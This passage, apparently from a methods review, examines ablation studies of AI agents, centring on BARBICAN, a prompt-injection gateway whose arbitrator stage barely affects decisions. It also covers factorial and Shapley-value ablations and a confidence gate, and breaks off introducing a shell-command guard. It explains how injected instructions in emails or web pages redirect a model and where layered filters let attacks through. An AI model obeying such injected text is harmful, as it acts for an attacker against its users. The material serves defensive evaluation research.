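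In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined developers' own tests for ten widely used agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines of this code and detected 34% of the mutants. The mutation score ranged from 4% to 71% across the test suites. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the change.

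The tests covered error-handling code especially poorly. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points and checked whether the tests had exercised every possible outcome. They had for 38% of the decisions about tool calls, but for only 9 of 51 decisions about error recovery. Coverage of policy guards was better, at 15 of 30, perhaps because a test can set the policy's answer directly. Such a test shows that the agent obeys the policy, but not that the policy gives the right answer. The researchers also generated new tests for recent versions of the agents. These found 88 previously unknown bugs, 69 of which the developers confirmed.

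Safeguards are common. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, an agent had several routes to similar powers, and 142 of those 152 had approval or authorization controls. Yet tests with adversarial inputs or failures over several tool calls were rare. An ablation that relied on the existing tests in projects like these would probably show no effect from many of the controls.

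## A prompt-injection gateway where switching a stage off has three meanings

To break a layer of the ordering agent, its developers had to choose what the broken version would do, such as never rejecting a request. Engineers face the same choice when they switch off a stage of a security filter, and it can determine the result. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, measured the effect of this choice on BARBICAN, a gateway that their research group had built to protect AI agents from prompt injection. Switching off one stage and letting its inputs through changed 674 of 25,000 decisions. Blocking those inputs instead would have changed only 12. Unlike the ordering agent's uncovered slices, which lacked tests, this stage was reached by 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts.

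### The path of a prompt through the gateway

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model will follow them. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the text it is processing as one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. No product can remove the risk entirely, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Many defenses therefore combine several imperfect filters.

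BARBICAN sits between a language model and the tools it calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Somewhat simplified, a prompt takes this path:

1. Fixed rules look for known attack phrases and suspicious commands. A memory compares the text with 118 stored patterns, and a very close match leads straight to a block.
2. A semantic stage scores the prompt by how closely its meaning resembles that of stored examples.
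3. The gateway combines these signals into a risk score. It allows prompts below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one and treats the rest as borderline. A late check can still block a prompt that the gateway has allowed.
4. A small neural classifier, the *arbitrator*, labels each borderline prompt "malicious" or "benign".
5. A "malicious" label leads to a block. A "benign" label releases the prompt only if it also passes a gate with eight further conditions. Otherwise the case stays unresolved and goes to a fallback, which blocks it unless the remaining evidence against it is weak.

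This design keeps easy cases away from the slow classifier. The test set contained 12,500 attacks and 12,500 harmless prompts. With every stage on, the gateway blocked 10,084 of the attacks (80.67%) and 520 of the harmless prompts (4.16%). Of the 7,453 borderline prompts that reached the arbitrator, 7,216 (96.82%) were attacks and 237 were harmless.

### Three meanings of "off"

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested the arbitrator in four ways. *Deletion* switches a component off, so that its inputs take some other path. *Substitution* leaves the component in place but fixes its output, here to "malicious" or "benign" for every prompt. *Repair* corrects a fault in the component. *Transplant* replaces it with a different component that has worked well elsewhere. Repair and transplant test whether improving the component improves the system.

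With the arbitrator off, its inputs have three possible paths. The researchers ran only the first version, and the other two figures follow from their substitution runs:

| Path of the borderline prompts with the arbitrator off | Decisions changed, of 25,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Through the gateway, as allowed prompts | 674 |
| To the fallback for unresolved cases | 128 to 140 |
| Straight to a block | 12 |

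The off switch in BARBICAN's own code lets the prompts through. The late check then blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 passed, all but one of them attacks. Twelve of the 686 had also passed with the arbitrator on, so switching it off changed 674 decisions, adding 673 missed attacks and removing one false alarm. A conventional ablation table would credit the arbitrator with 673 detections.

If the borderline prompts are blocked, the gateway does slightly better without its arbitrator instead of worse. With the arbitrator on, it released 12 of these prompts, all attacks. Blocking the whole group stops those 12 and changes nothing else. The fallback gives a figure in between because it releases some prompts, but under a stricter rule than the one for allowed prompts. That figure is a range because, in the run it comes from, 12 prompts left through the release gate instead of going to the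 fallback, which might have blocked them.

Each of the three numbers is correct for its version of "off", but each combines the effect of losing the arbitrator's answers with the effect of the rule that takes over. Substitution changes only the answers, not the rules. Fixing the answer to "malicious" changed 12 decisions, and fixing it to "benign" changed 140 others. The arbitrator's answers can therefore affect at most 152 of the 25,000 outcomes, or 0.61%, and all 152 prompts are attacks.

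The gap between 674 and 140 also depends on a labeling convention. When the fallback or the late check releases a prompt on weak evidence, the gateway marks it "allow_limited" but executes it like any other request. If a team treated that label as a block, letting the borderline prompts through would change no decisions, and fixing the answer to "benign" would change 12. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report results under both conventions. Under either one, the arbitrator's quality hardly affects the outcome.

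### The most that any classifier could add

Suppose the gateway simply blocked every borderline prompt. A classifier could improve on that only by answering "benign" for some of them, because "malicious" leads to the same block. A "benign" answer makes a difference only if the gateway then releases the prompt. Releasing a harmless prompt avoids a false alarm, and releasing an attack loses a detection. So:

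gain over blocking everything ≤ number of harmless borderline prompts that a "benign" answer can release

The group contained 237 harmless prompts, so no classifier could gain more than 237 decisions, or about 1% of the benchmark, over a rule that blocks everything. The run with every answer fixed to "benign" lowers that limit to zero, because all 152 borderline prompts it released were attacks. Even a perfect classifier could only have tied with the blocking rule, and one that answered "benign" too often could have let through as many as 152 attacks.

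Those 237 harmless prompts made up almost half of the gateway's 520 false alarms, so the arbitrator would have been useful if it had cleared them, but the release gate prevented this. Of the 7,453 borderline prompts, 7,441 failed the gate's semantic-score condition even when every answer was "benign".

The limit explains a repair that would otherwise be puzzling. Throughout the gateway's recorded evaluation, the arbitrator received garbled text because of a wrong setting in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for the model. The setting put markers for unknown words between the real ones. Over the whole benchmark, the arbitrator's AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, was 0.392, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855.

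The gateway then caught slightly fewer attacks, 80.34% instead of 80.67%. The repaired arbitrator labeled 2,747 borderline prompts "benign", about twice the previous 1,342. Because so few of the borderline prompts were harmless, 93.3% of those labels were wrong. The gateway ignored nearly all of them but released 53 prompts, all attacks, compared with 12 before the repair. The gateway's accuracy, precision and recall had not revealed the broken tokenizer, because the arbitrator could barely affect them.

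The repaired classifier was arguably still mediocre, so the researchers replaced it with Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier from Meta. Its AUC on the borderline prompts was 0.916, compared with 0.368 for the original classifier. The swap changed only 16 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 202 of the 237 harmless prompts "benign", but the gateway released none of them.

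When the researchers put the same classifier in the semantic stage instead, 1,015 decisions changed. The share of attacks caught rose to 81.31% and the false alarm rate fell to 3.69%. The semantic stage helps decide which prompts count as borderline, so its scores affect the outcome in a way that the arbitrator's answers do not. The arbitrator also slows the gateway. Fixing its answer to "malicious", which skips the classifier, cut the average time per prompt from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds.

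### Stages for which deletion gives a fair answer

BARBICAN's late check is a real example of such agreement. It examined 15,605 allowed prompts, 22.75% of them attacks, and blocked 1,221, of which 1,146 were attacks. When the researchers switched it off, the gateway missed those 1,146 attacks and raised 75 fewer false alarms. "Off" has one natural meaning here, since a prompt already allowed stays allowed. Substituting other rules for the check confirms that its choices matter. Blocking 1,221 of the same prompts at random would have caught only about 278 attacks, and blocking all 15,605 would have stopped every harmless prompt as well.

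Deletion is also easier to interpret when a system does no routing. LLM Guard, an open-source defense, runs every scanner on every input and raises a flag if any scanner does, so removing a scanner removes exactly the flags that it alone had raised. On a set of 2,003 attacks and harmless texts, removing the code scanner lowered the share of attacks caught from 57.9% to 42.1% and the false alarm rate from 24.1% to 11.2%. These figures correctly measure the scanner's contribution on this test set, but they don't establish that it was detecting attacks, because it flagged every document about code from one source, with or without an attack. Determining whether a scanner detects attacks requires examining the cases it flagged.

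### What published ablations leave out

Developers of layered defenses usually credit a part with the detections lost when they remove it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş criticize this practice, including in their own earlier work. They quote the claim, made for a defense called Spotlight-Guard, that an ablation "isolates each layer's contribution". They found no figures for the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that reached the removed stage in any of the layered defenses they cite.

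*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does state where a removed stage's inputs go. Its system, also called ADR, looks for attacks on AI agents at Uber. A language model first sorts sessions quickly, and a slower reasoning agent investigates the suspicious ones. When the quick sorting is removed, every session goes to the reasoning agent. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them attacks, this raised the share of attacks caught from 66.7% to 80.5%. It also raised false alarms from zero to two, the cost per task by 29% and the average delay by 52%.

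Because the path of unsorted sessions is explicit, a reader can see that the quick sorting saves money and avoids a few false alarms but misses some attacks. If Li and colleagues had let the unsorted sessions pass, the same stage would have looked indispensable. Their comparison has a small flaw, because a share of 0.805 is impossible with 42 attacks (33 of 42 is 0.786 and 34 of 42 is 0.810), whereas 33 of 41 rounds to 0.805. One attack probably dropped out of the run without sorting, so the two runs may not cover quite the same tasks.

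For a stage that receives only part of the traffic, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş want authors to report the mix of attacks and harmless inputs that reaches the stage, the result of a substitution alongside that of every deletion, and which internal states count as a block. Authors should also report where the removed stage's inputs go, since the three versions of "off" give such different figures.

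The mix of prompts reaching the arbitrator matters because it can differ greatly between a benchmark and real use. Half of BARBICAN's test set was attacks, and the arbitrator received 57.7% of the attacks but only 1.9% of the harmless prompts. If those rates held in a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the arbitrator would receive about 577 attacks and 19,000 harmless prompts per million. About 97% of its traffic would then be harmless, whereas about 97% was malicious in the test.

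A rule that blocks every borderline prompt would look far worse in that service, and a good classifier could be worth having. On the benchmark, releasing every prompt that Prompt Guard 2 labeled "benign" would have freed 202 harmless prompts and 1,596 attacks. In the imagined service, it would free about 16,000 harmless prompts and 128 attacks per million. That could be acceptable, depending on how much damage an attack can do. The present release gate would prevent it, because the gate lets almost nothing through regardless of the classifier's label.

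ADR shows how much real traffic can differ from a test set. The full system raised no false alarms on its benchmark, but at Uber, where nearly all activity is harmless, analysts labeled 49% of the alerts they reviewed as false positives. Many of these were complicated but legitimate sessions.

### An automatic check with two constants

Substitution is simple enough to automate. After each change to a pipeline, a script can run the tests with a stage's output fixed to one constant, run them again with the opposite constant, and count the decisions that differ from the normal run. If both counts are close to zero, the stage's output has almost no effect on the decisions. BARBICAN's counts of 12 and 140 would have drawn attention to the arbitrator while its tokenizer was still broken. The check needs both constants because a stage that nearly always outputs "malicious" will seem to have no influence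 if it is only fixed to "malicious".

The check would not catch a stage that changes many decisions but has no skill at making them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studies CASCADE, an earlier gateway by the same group that can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. Its language-model stage reviewed 1,628 of 5,000 inputs and turned 1,492 referrals into blocks. If that stage had always answered "benign", those referrals would have stayed with the human reviewers, so the check would count well over a thousand changes and pass the stage as influential.

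Yet the model did no better than a constant answer. A stub that always answered "malicious" would have given a different result from the model in 136 cases. The stub would have been right in 70 of those and the model in 66. The stub would also have saved about 2.5 seconds per reviewed input. A useful automatic check should therefore compare the stage's accuracy with that of each constant answer, as well as count changed results.

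In CASCADE, the count also depends on the definition of a detection. If referring an input to a person counts as a detection, as blocking it does, the review model changes no result, so the gateway's accuracy is the same with or without it. But the model shortened the queue for human reviewers from 3,424 inputs to 1,932. It also blocked 49 harmless inputs that a person might have cleared.

A high count can mislead too, because fixing a stage's output to a constant may also affect how later prompts are handled. BARBICAN has an undocumented rule that lowers its thresholds for a user once more than 62.5% of that user's requests have failed to get through, and the test sends every prompt under one user name. When the researchers made the late check block everything it saw, this rule took effect before the first measured prompt. The number of borderline prompts doubled to 14,944, and the gateway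 blocked 96.9% of harmless prompts. Much of that change came from the rule. To isolate the late check, the researchers recalculated the outcomes from the logs of the normal run, keeping everything else unchanged.

Finally, engineers can run the check only on stages they know about. The late check appears in none of BARBICAN's design documents, although deleting it loses more detections than deleting any other part the researchers tried. CASCADE has an output guard that is supposed to inspect what a tool returns. The test set contained no tool responses, so the software ran the guard on the first 100 characters of the input. With the review model off, the gateway blocked 23 harmless inputs, all because of this guard. One was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. An engineer relying on the design documents would have blamed the input filters.

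### A reserve or a disconnected part?

BARBICAN's arbitrator had almost no influence on this benchmark. In an ordinary test, one would expect that result from either a safety reserve or a part whose answers never affect the decision. The two would behave differently if conditions changed, and the study contains some evidence on that.

The researchers also ran the gateway on 3,003 records drawn from the original public collections. Of the 2,003 that were either attacks or ordinary harmless texts, 323 reached the arbitrator, and only 43.65% of those were attacks, so a good classifier had far more room to help. The transplanted Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 114 harmless inputs "benign", but the gateway blocked all 114 anyway, and no decision changed. Because "benign" answers had effectively no influence on the outcome even on this set, the skewed traffic can't be the only reason for the arbitrator's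 lack of influence.

The arbitrator could affect decisions once an earlier stage changed. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the semantic stage, the scores were different and prompts could pass the release gate. Using Prompt Guard 2 as the arbitrator as well then changed 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse, and the gate released prompts 735 times. Upgrading another component can therefore make a previously irrelevant arbitrator harmful, so a check that found no influence needs repeating after every such upgrade.

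These results don't show that the arbitrator protects anything, but the study did not test the condition in which it would be most likely to do so. The gateway blocks a prompt when the arbitrator answers "malicious", and the fallback nearly always blocks it even when the arbitrator answers "benign". Each can make up for the loss of the other, much as the fallback in the refund agent could make up for a missing cap. If a team later changed the fallback to let unresolved cases through, perhaps after complaints about false alarms, the arbitrator's "malicious" answers might become the main protection against borderline prompts. After the repair, 98.85% of those answers were correct on the benchmark, though always answering "malicious" would have been correct 96.82% of the time.

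The team could therefore test the arbitrator's role by disabling the fallback, so that unresolved prompts pass through, and comparing the arbitrator's real answers with both constants on a borderline set that includes plenty of harmless prompts. If the real answers stopped most attacks and let most harmless prompts through, the arbitrator would be a reserve for the fallback. If the outcomes stayed the same whatever it answered, it would be disconnected. It could also be connected but no better than a constant, like CASCADE's review model. The team should repeat the comparison with the semantic stage degraded, since the arbitrator might be a reserve for that stage instead.

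The evidence on the arbitrator and the review model comes from two gateways, BARBICAN and CASCADE, which the researchers built. They have released the logs of the BARBICAN runs but not its source code or the full benchmark, so outsiders can recalculate the results but can't repeat the runs. The benchmark is also artificial. More than four fifths of its prompts came from the project's own generator, and a simple model that saw only the first word of each prompt could classify 96.7% of them correctly. On the records from the public collections, the gateway caught 31.2% of attacks and blocked 18.0% of ordinary harmless texts. Exact counts such as 674 and 12 are therefore unlikely to hold for another gateway, but the argument about the limit still applies because it depends only on which inputs a "benign" answer can release. Any team can count those inputs in its own system with one extra run.

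## Five agent components tested in all 32 combinations

BARBICAN's arbitrator and fallback can each make up for the loss of the other, so switching off one part at a time can miss what the two do together. A *factorial ablation* measures such interactions by testing components in combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran one on a simple AI agent, testing all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five optional components. On one of the two benchmarks, the agent did better with a single component than with all five.

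### One component against five

Each component is a block of text in the agent's prompt. Planning is an instruction to plan before each action. Tool use provides commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. Memory is an instruction to keep track of what the agent has found, structured reasoning is a fixed sequence of thoughts to follow, and reflection is an instruction to check after each step whether the agent is getting closer to an answer. The agent gets at most four steps per question.

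Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. The HotpotQA score is again called F1, but here it measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Most of the results come from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

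On HotpotQA, the 8B model averaged 0.233 over ten runs with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Liu also reports ten-run averages for nine other combinations that include tools, all below 0.233. On GSM8K, accuracy was 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five components, and 22% with tools alone.

Picking the best of 31 smaller combinations favors those that scored high by chance. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the first HotpotQA run, well above its ten-run average, though it still beat the full system in eight of the ten runs. The GSM8K result comes from a single run, so the 19-point gap is probably an overestimate. Some of the gap is probably real, because the four best combinations all included tools and reflection and left out planning. An ordinary leave-one-out ablation would have found most of this gain, since removing only planning from the full system raised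 accuracy from 24% to 42%.

The interference also seems to fade as models improve. With the 70B model, the best combination scored 0.441 on HotpotQA and the full system scored 0.372, but the difference was not statistically significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components together scored 0.398.

### Averaging over every starting point

The effect of a component can depend on what else is present. Adding reflection to tools raised the 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Yet removing reflection from the full system also raised the score, from 0.372 to 0.429. The first comparison suggests keeping reflection and the second suggests deleting it. (Each figure comes from one run, so part of the contradiction may be noise.)

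The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, averages over all such starting points. Imagine adding the components one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when each arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With *n* components, and *v*(*S*) for the score of the agent with the set of components *S*:

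Shapley value of *i* = sum, over every set *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of components in *S*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before *i*. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to agents. They replaced each module with a weaker model's version instead of deleting it, so their values measure the gain over that version.

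Two components can be added in only two orders. In the 8B model's first HotpotQA run, the agent scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tools alone, 0.050 with reflection alone and 0.212 with both.

- If tools come first, they add 0.237, and reflection then changes the score by −0.072.
- If reflection comes first, it adds 0.003, and tools then add 0.162.

The Shapley value of tools is the average of 0.237 and 0.162, or 0.1995. For reflection, it is the average of −0.072 and 0.003, or −0.0345. The two values add up to 0.165, which equals the difference between having both components and having neither.

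Five components can be added in 120 different orders. Liu calculated the values below from the 32 scores of a single run with the 8B model. The leave-one-out column shows how much the HotpotQA score fell when a component was removed from the full system, so a negative number means removing it raised the score.

| Component | Leave-one-out, HotpotQA | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
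| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Reasoning | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.044 | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.003 | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning looks harmless on HotpotQA under leave-one-out, but its Shapley value is clearly negative on both benchmarks. Reflection's effect on HotpotQA is close to zero by either measure, but it ranged from −0.072 when reflection was added to tools alone to +0.107 when it was added to planning, tools and reasoning. The +0.107 gain was probably luck, because over ten runs the same addition lowered the score slightly, from 0.181 to 0.170. A Shapley value is steadier than any single comparison because it averages over 16 of them, but it can't show which of the 16 differences are real rather than noise.

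Half of the HotpotQA comparisons also provide little information about the other components, because without the tools block the agent had no command for submitting an answer. No combination without that block scored above 0.099, so the other components had little room to help or harm, yet the Shapley values include these cases. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) had the same problem when testing three mechanisms. It reports no interactions because the four of eight combinations that lacked one particular mechanism all scored 0%.

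The presence of tools explains about 86% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores, which also weakens Liu's conclusion that developers can assess each component independently. Liu bases this conclusion on a model that adds up the components' separate effects and explains 91.6% of the variation. Most of that fit comes from tools, so it is weak evidence of how the other four components combine.

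### Two guards that cover for each other

Suppose the refund agent has two guards against oversized payments, and either one catches them all. The agent handles 90% of a test set correctly with both guards or either one alone, and 70% with neither. A leave-one-out ablation therefore gives each guard a score of zero. If the engineers delete both guards because of those scores, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points.

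The *interaction* between two parts is the effect of one when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent. Here it is 0 − 20 = −20 points. Each guard has a Shapley value of 10, because whichever is added first contributes 20 points and the other contributes nothing. These positive values are a reason not to delete both guards. But a guard that always added 10 points would have the same Shapley value, and deleting it would immediately lower the score by 10. Only the four separate scores show that the shop can lose either guard but not both. The engineers could also delete one guard and repeat the ablation on the smaller system, where removing the remaining guard would lower the score by the full 20 points.

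*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports an extreme case inside a neural network trained to sort. Removing a single part from a redundant group lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%.

One component can also back up another much better than the other backs it up. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, studied an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested three tools (library search, compiler feedback and drafting) in all eight combinations on 400 theorems, using GPT-5.2. Searching Lean's library for definitions raised the share of faithful translations by 12.4 points without compiler feedback, but by only 1.2 points with it, apparently because the compiler's error messages supplied much of the same information.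 Search made up for much less of the loss when feedback was missing, since feedback still added about 27 points with search available, compared with 38 without it. Search was still useful alongside feedback, as it cut the number of compiler calls by 30% when the drafting tool was off.

The network-attack detector NetAgent is the most extreme case among AI agents. Its knowledge base describes attacks as patterns in traffic. For instance, a long-lived connection with small, widely spaced packets may indicate secret cryptocurrency mining. Fu and colleagues found that removing the knowledge base lowered F1 by 5.39 points when the agent had trained classifiers and by 68.94 points when it didn't, which implies an interaction of about −64 points. The first drop was the smallest among the four parts they removed, and the second was larger than the drop from removing any of the other three.

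F1 can't fall below zero, so the agent without classifiers must have scored at least 68.94 with its knowledge base. Removing both must therefore lower F1 by about 69 points or more. Losing the classifiers is also a realistic danger. When Fu and colleagues trained existing detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the best reached an F1 of about 3%, while NetAgent reached 90%. A team that deleted the knowledge base to avoid maintaining a component that adds 5 points would be relying on classifiers of a kind that can fail on unfamiliar traffic.

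### Half the runs, and what they mix together

A factorial design uses data efficiently because every run counts towards every component's average effect. On each benchmark, Liu's 32 combinations provide 1,600 answers with planning and 1,600 without it. But each added component doubles the number of combinations, so ten components would need 1,024. Some methods estimate Shapley values from fewer combinations, but as *SkillShapley* (2026) points out, most of them assume that testing a combination takes few resources, which is rarely true of agents.

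A *fractional factorial* runs a carefully chosen part of the full set. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one for an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. They tested four additions to it:

- *retrieval*, a search by meaning through the simulator's documentation
- *memory*, a short cheat sheet in the prompt
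- a *validator*, which the agent can call to check its files while working
- a *stop hook*, which checks the files when the agent tries to finish and sends it back if they fail

Ho and colleagues ran eight of the 16 combinations in the full factorial, those with an even number of additions: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each addition is on in four runs and off in the other four. Within each group of four, the other three additions are each on in two runs, so their separate effects cancel when the groups are compared. On ordinary tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground processes, retrieval lowered the score by an average of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average effects of the other three additions were within 0.011 of zero.

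Halving the runs makes some effects inseparable, or *confounded*. In all eight runs, whenever the validator and the stop hook are in the same state (both on or both off), retrieval and memory also match each other. An interaction within the first pair therefore can't be distinguished from one within the second. The same is true for the other two ways of splitting the four additions into pairs. Each addition's own effect is also confounded with the three-way interaction of the other three.

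This is a problem because the validator and the stop hook run the same check on GEOS files, so they are the pair most likely to compensate if the other is removed. Based on the published scores, the interaction between these two and the interaction between retrieval and memory add up to about 0.0035. Perhaps neither pair interacts, or the two interactions cancel each other out.

With five components, half the runs are enough to separate all the pairs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how to train small language models, tested five design choices in the 16 combinations with an odd number switched on. This separates single effects and pairwise interactions from each other, though not from interactions among three or more. Liu could have saved half the runs this way. On HotpotQA, the 16 odd combinations give average effects of +0.158 for tools, −0.051 for planning and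 +0.004 for reflection. All 32 give +0.162, −0.033 and +0.006. (These averages weight every combination equally, so they differ slightly from the Shapley values.)

*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) gives the usual justification for testing only a fraction of the combinations, which is that higher-order interactions are negligible. Safeguards that back each other up violate that assumption. Suppose there are three guards and any one of them is enough to prevent a failure. If we test only the four combinations with an odd number of guards switched on, all four runs give the same score, because they leave out the run with no guards, the only one that would fail. I would use a fraction for a first look at many components and then test every combination of any suspected backups. For two components, that takes four runs: with both, with only the first, with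 only the second, and with neither.

Even a full factorial experiment can leave it unclear whether two components interact. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from long documents. A check for missing parts of the answer added 0.51 points on a five-point scale when the system could not search by table of contents, and 0.27 when it could. The difference may mean that the two features cover the same gaps, but this was the only one of eleven interactions distinguishable from noise, and chance alone would produce about one. Chong treats the result as only suggestive.

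### When several parts go at once

Some ablations remove several parts together, often because the code links them. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, ran a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants store beliefs and act on them. A gate decides which observations become lasting beliefs. Without it, the average number of stored beliefs per run rose from 817 to 44,021, and the actions accepted under the settlement's rules fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per simulated week.

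Removing the gate took away the novelty filter, the limit on how much an inhabitant takes in, and the path by which observations enter memory. One of these may have prevented the whole collapse by itself, or either of two may have been enough. Marsden and colleagues therefore claim only that the three matter as a group. To determine what each part contributes, they would have to test the parts separately and in combination, if the code allows it.

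A claim about a group of components can be more accurate and more useful than any score for a single component, as "keep at least one of these" is for the two refund guards.

### Should a team delete what interferes?

Liu recommends testing subsets of components for each task and model before assuming that more is better. This is sound advice for a component meant to help on every input. Planning lowered accuracy on GSM8K and made the prompt longer, so a team using that model for that kind of problem should probably drop it, though rewording the prompt might be an alternative. When Liu paraphrased the prompts in three ways, tools alone always beat the full system on HotpotQA, but the margin ranged from 3% to 20%, and the ranking of the combinations changed considerably. Liu suspects that the components interfere with one another by crowding the model's context, but the experiments did not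 confirm any mechanism.

The same evidence is much weaker for a safety reserve, because HotpotQA and GSM8K contain ordinary questions and Liu did not make the search tool fail or feed the agent false information. If reflection were useful mainly for recovering from a failed search, none of the 32 combinations would have shown it. A component that changes nothing in any test case, whichever other components are present, has a Shapley value of zero. Detecting its value requires testing the conditions in which it helps, however many combinations are tested.

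Marsden and colleagues found an example of this in the same settlement, where a tribunal decides whether sabotage caused a mine collapse and can consult the inhabitants' beliefs. In 110 runs, the researchers tested five levels of physical evidence, each with and without access to beliefs. Access never increased the number of correct verdicts. With no usable physical evidence, it led to 60 false accusations in 102 verdicts, compared with none when the tribunal could not consult beliefs. But in these runs the saboteurs always struck at night, unseen. When the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, access to beliefs let the tribunal name the right culprit in 16 of 107 verdicts, with gains in 9 of the 11 simulated worlds. The tribunal still made 55 false accusations when the physical evidence was unusable.

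The stop hook in the simulator study also looked useless on one set of tasks and valuable on another. Its average effect was −0.008 on the ordinary GEOS tasks and +0.168 on 30 tasks for OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow. Every version of the agent, even the one with no additions, produced all the required files for OpenFOAM, so the hook must have improved what was in them. Preventing missing files, the explanation Ho and colleagues give, can't fully account for the gain. The OpenFOAM result comes from a single run, but it is a good reason not to delete the hook because of the GEOS average alone.

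A team can treat the test condition as one more factor. Five components under ordinary and stressed conditions make 64 combinations, or 32 with a half fraction, and the team should report the two conditions separately instead of averaging them. It can also move safeguards out of the prompt and into ordinary code, so that they protect the system with less interference. The model reads prompt text on every request, even when nothing is wrong, but a rule in code, such as the refund cap, need not affect the model until a payment exceeds the limit.

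## Rules and gates that matter on one test set and not on another

A small language model that makes routine choices for an AI agent can refer uncertain choices to a larger model. When researchers removed that option, the agent's success on customer-service tasks stayed at 84.3%, but its success on household search tasks fell from 95.5% to 40.3%. Like the simulator agent's stop hook, the option appeared to help on one test set but not on another. How much researchers can learn about a component's value from such a contrast depends partly on how they chose the second test set.

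### A confidence gate that household searches need

*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AnyS1, an agent designed to save time and money. AnyS1 turns written procedures into programs. Ordinary code performs the fixed steps, and a large model writes any free text. A model with 4 billion parameters makes choices from short lists of options, such as which search result to open. It gives each option a probability, and if the highest is below a threshold, a *confidence gate* refers the choice to the large model.

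| Benchmark | Result with the gate | Result without it | Choices referred to the large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOPBench (customer service) | 84.3% | 84.3% | 2.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping, score out of 100) | 68.1 | 66.3 | 58.6% |
| ALFWorld (household search) | 95.5% | 40.3% | 49.6% |

The paper measures the drop on ALFWorld from 96.3%, but that is the result when the large model makes every choice. The gate itself accounts for the difference between 95.5% and 40.3%.

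The gate refers only one choice in 50 on SOPBench, which explains the result there. Its activation rate doesn't explain the result on WebShop, where the gate is most active but removing it lowered performance by only 1.8 points. The small model's error rate doesn't explain the contrast between WebShop and ALFWorld either, because the two models disagree on similar shares of choices, about 30% on WebShop and 32% on ALFWorld.

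The difference seems to depend on how much a wrong choice hurts the final result. On ALFWorld, the agent looks for objects in a house described in text, so it often has to choose where to search next. In development tests, the small model made the same search choice as the large one only 41.5% of the time, apparently because it lacks knowledge of where people keep things. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to search failures that build on one another over a long task. On WebShop, the agent can leave an unsuitable product and return to the results, and an imperfect purchase still earns partial credit. The large model's choices also weren't clearly better there, since it scored only 66.9 when it made all of them. The study didn't vary task length while keeping the type of choice the same, so weak search choices may explain the collapse as much as length does.

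A team that uses the agent only for shopping might reasonably remove the gate, which would cut the cost per task from 14% to 2% of what the large model costs when it follows the written procedures by itself. On SOPBench the cost is about 9% with or without the gate, so keeping it in reserve adds almost nothing.

### Rules tested on commands from their own catalogue

CARE is a guard that checks each shell command, a line of text that tells a computer what to do, before an AI agent runs it. It scores a command's structure, its type of action, the files it touches and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. A weighted sum of the four scores leads to "allow", "warn" or "deny". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took the 139 pattern rules from three sources:

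- 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.
- 31 come from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that an attacker can misuse to get around security restrictions.
- 16 are the researchers' own.

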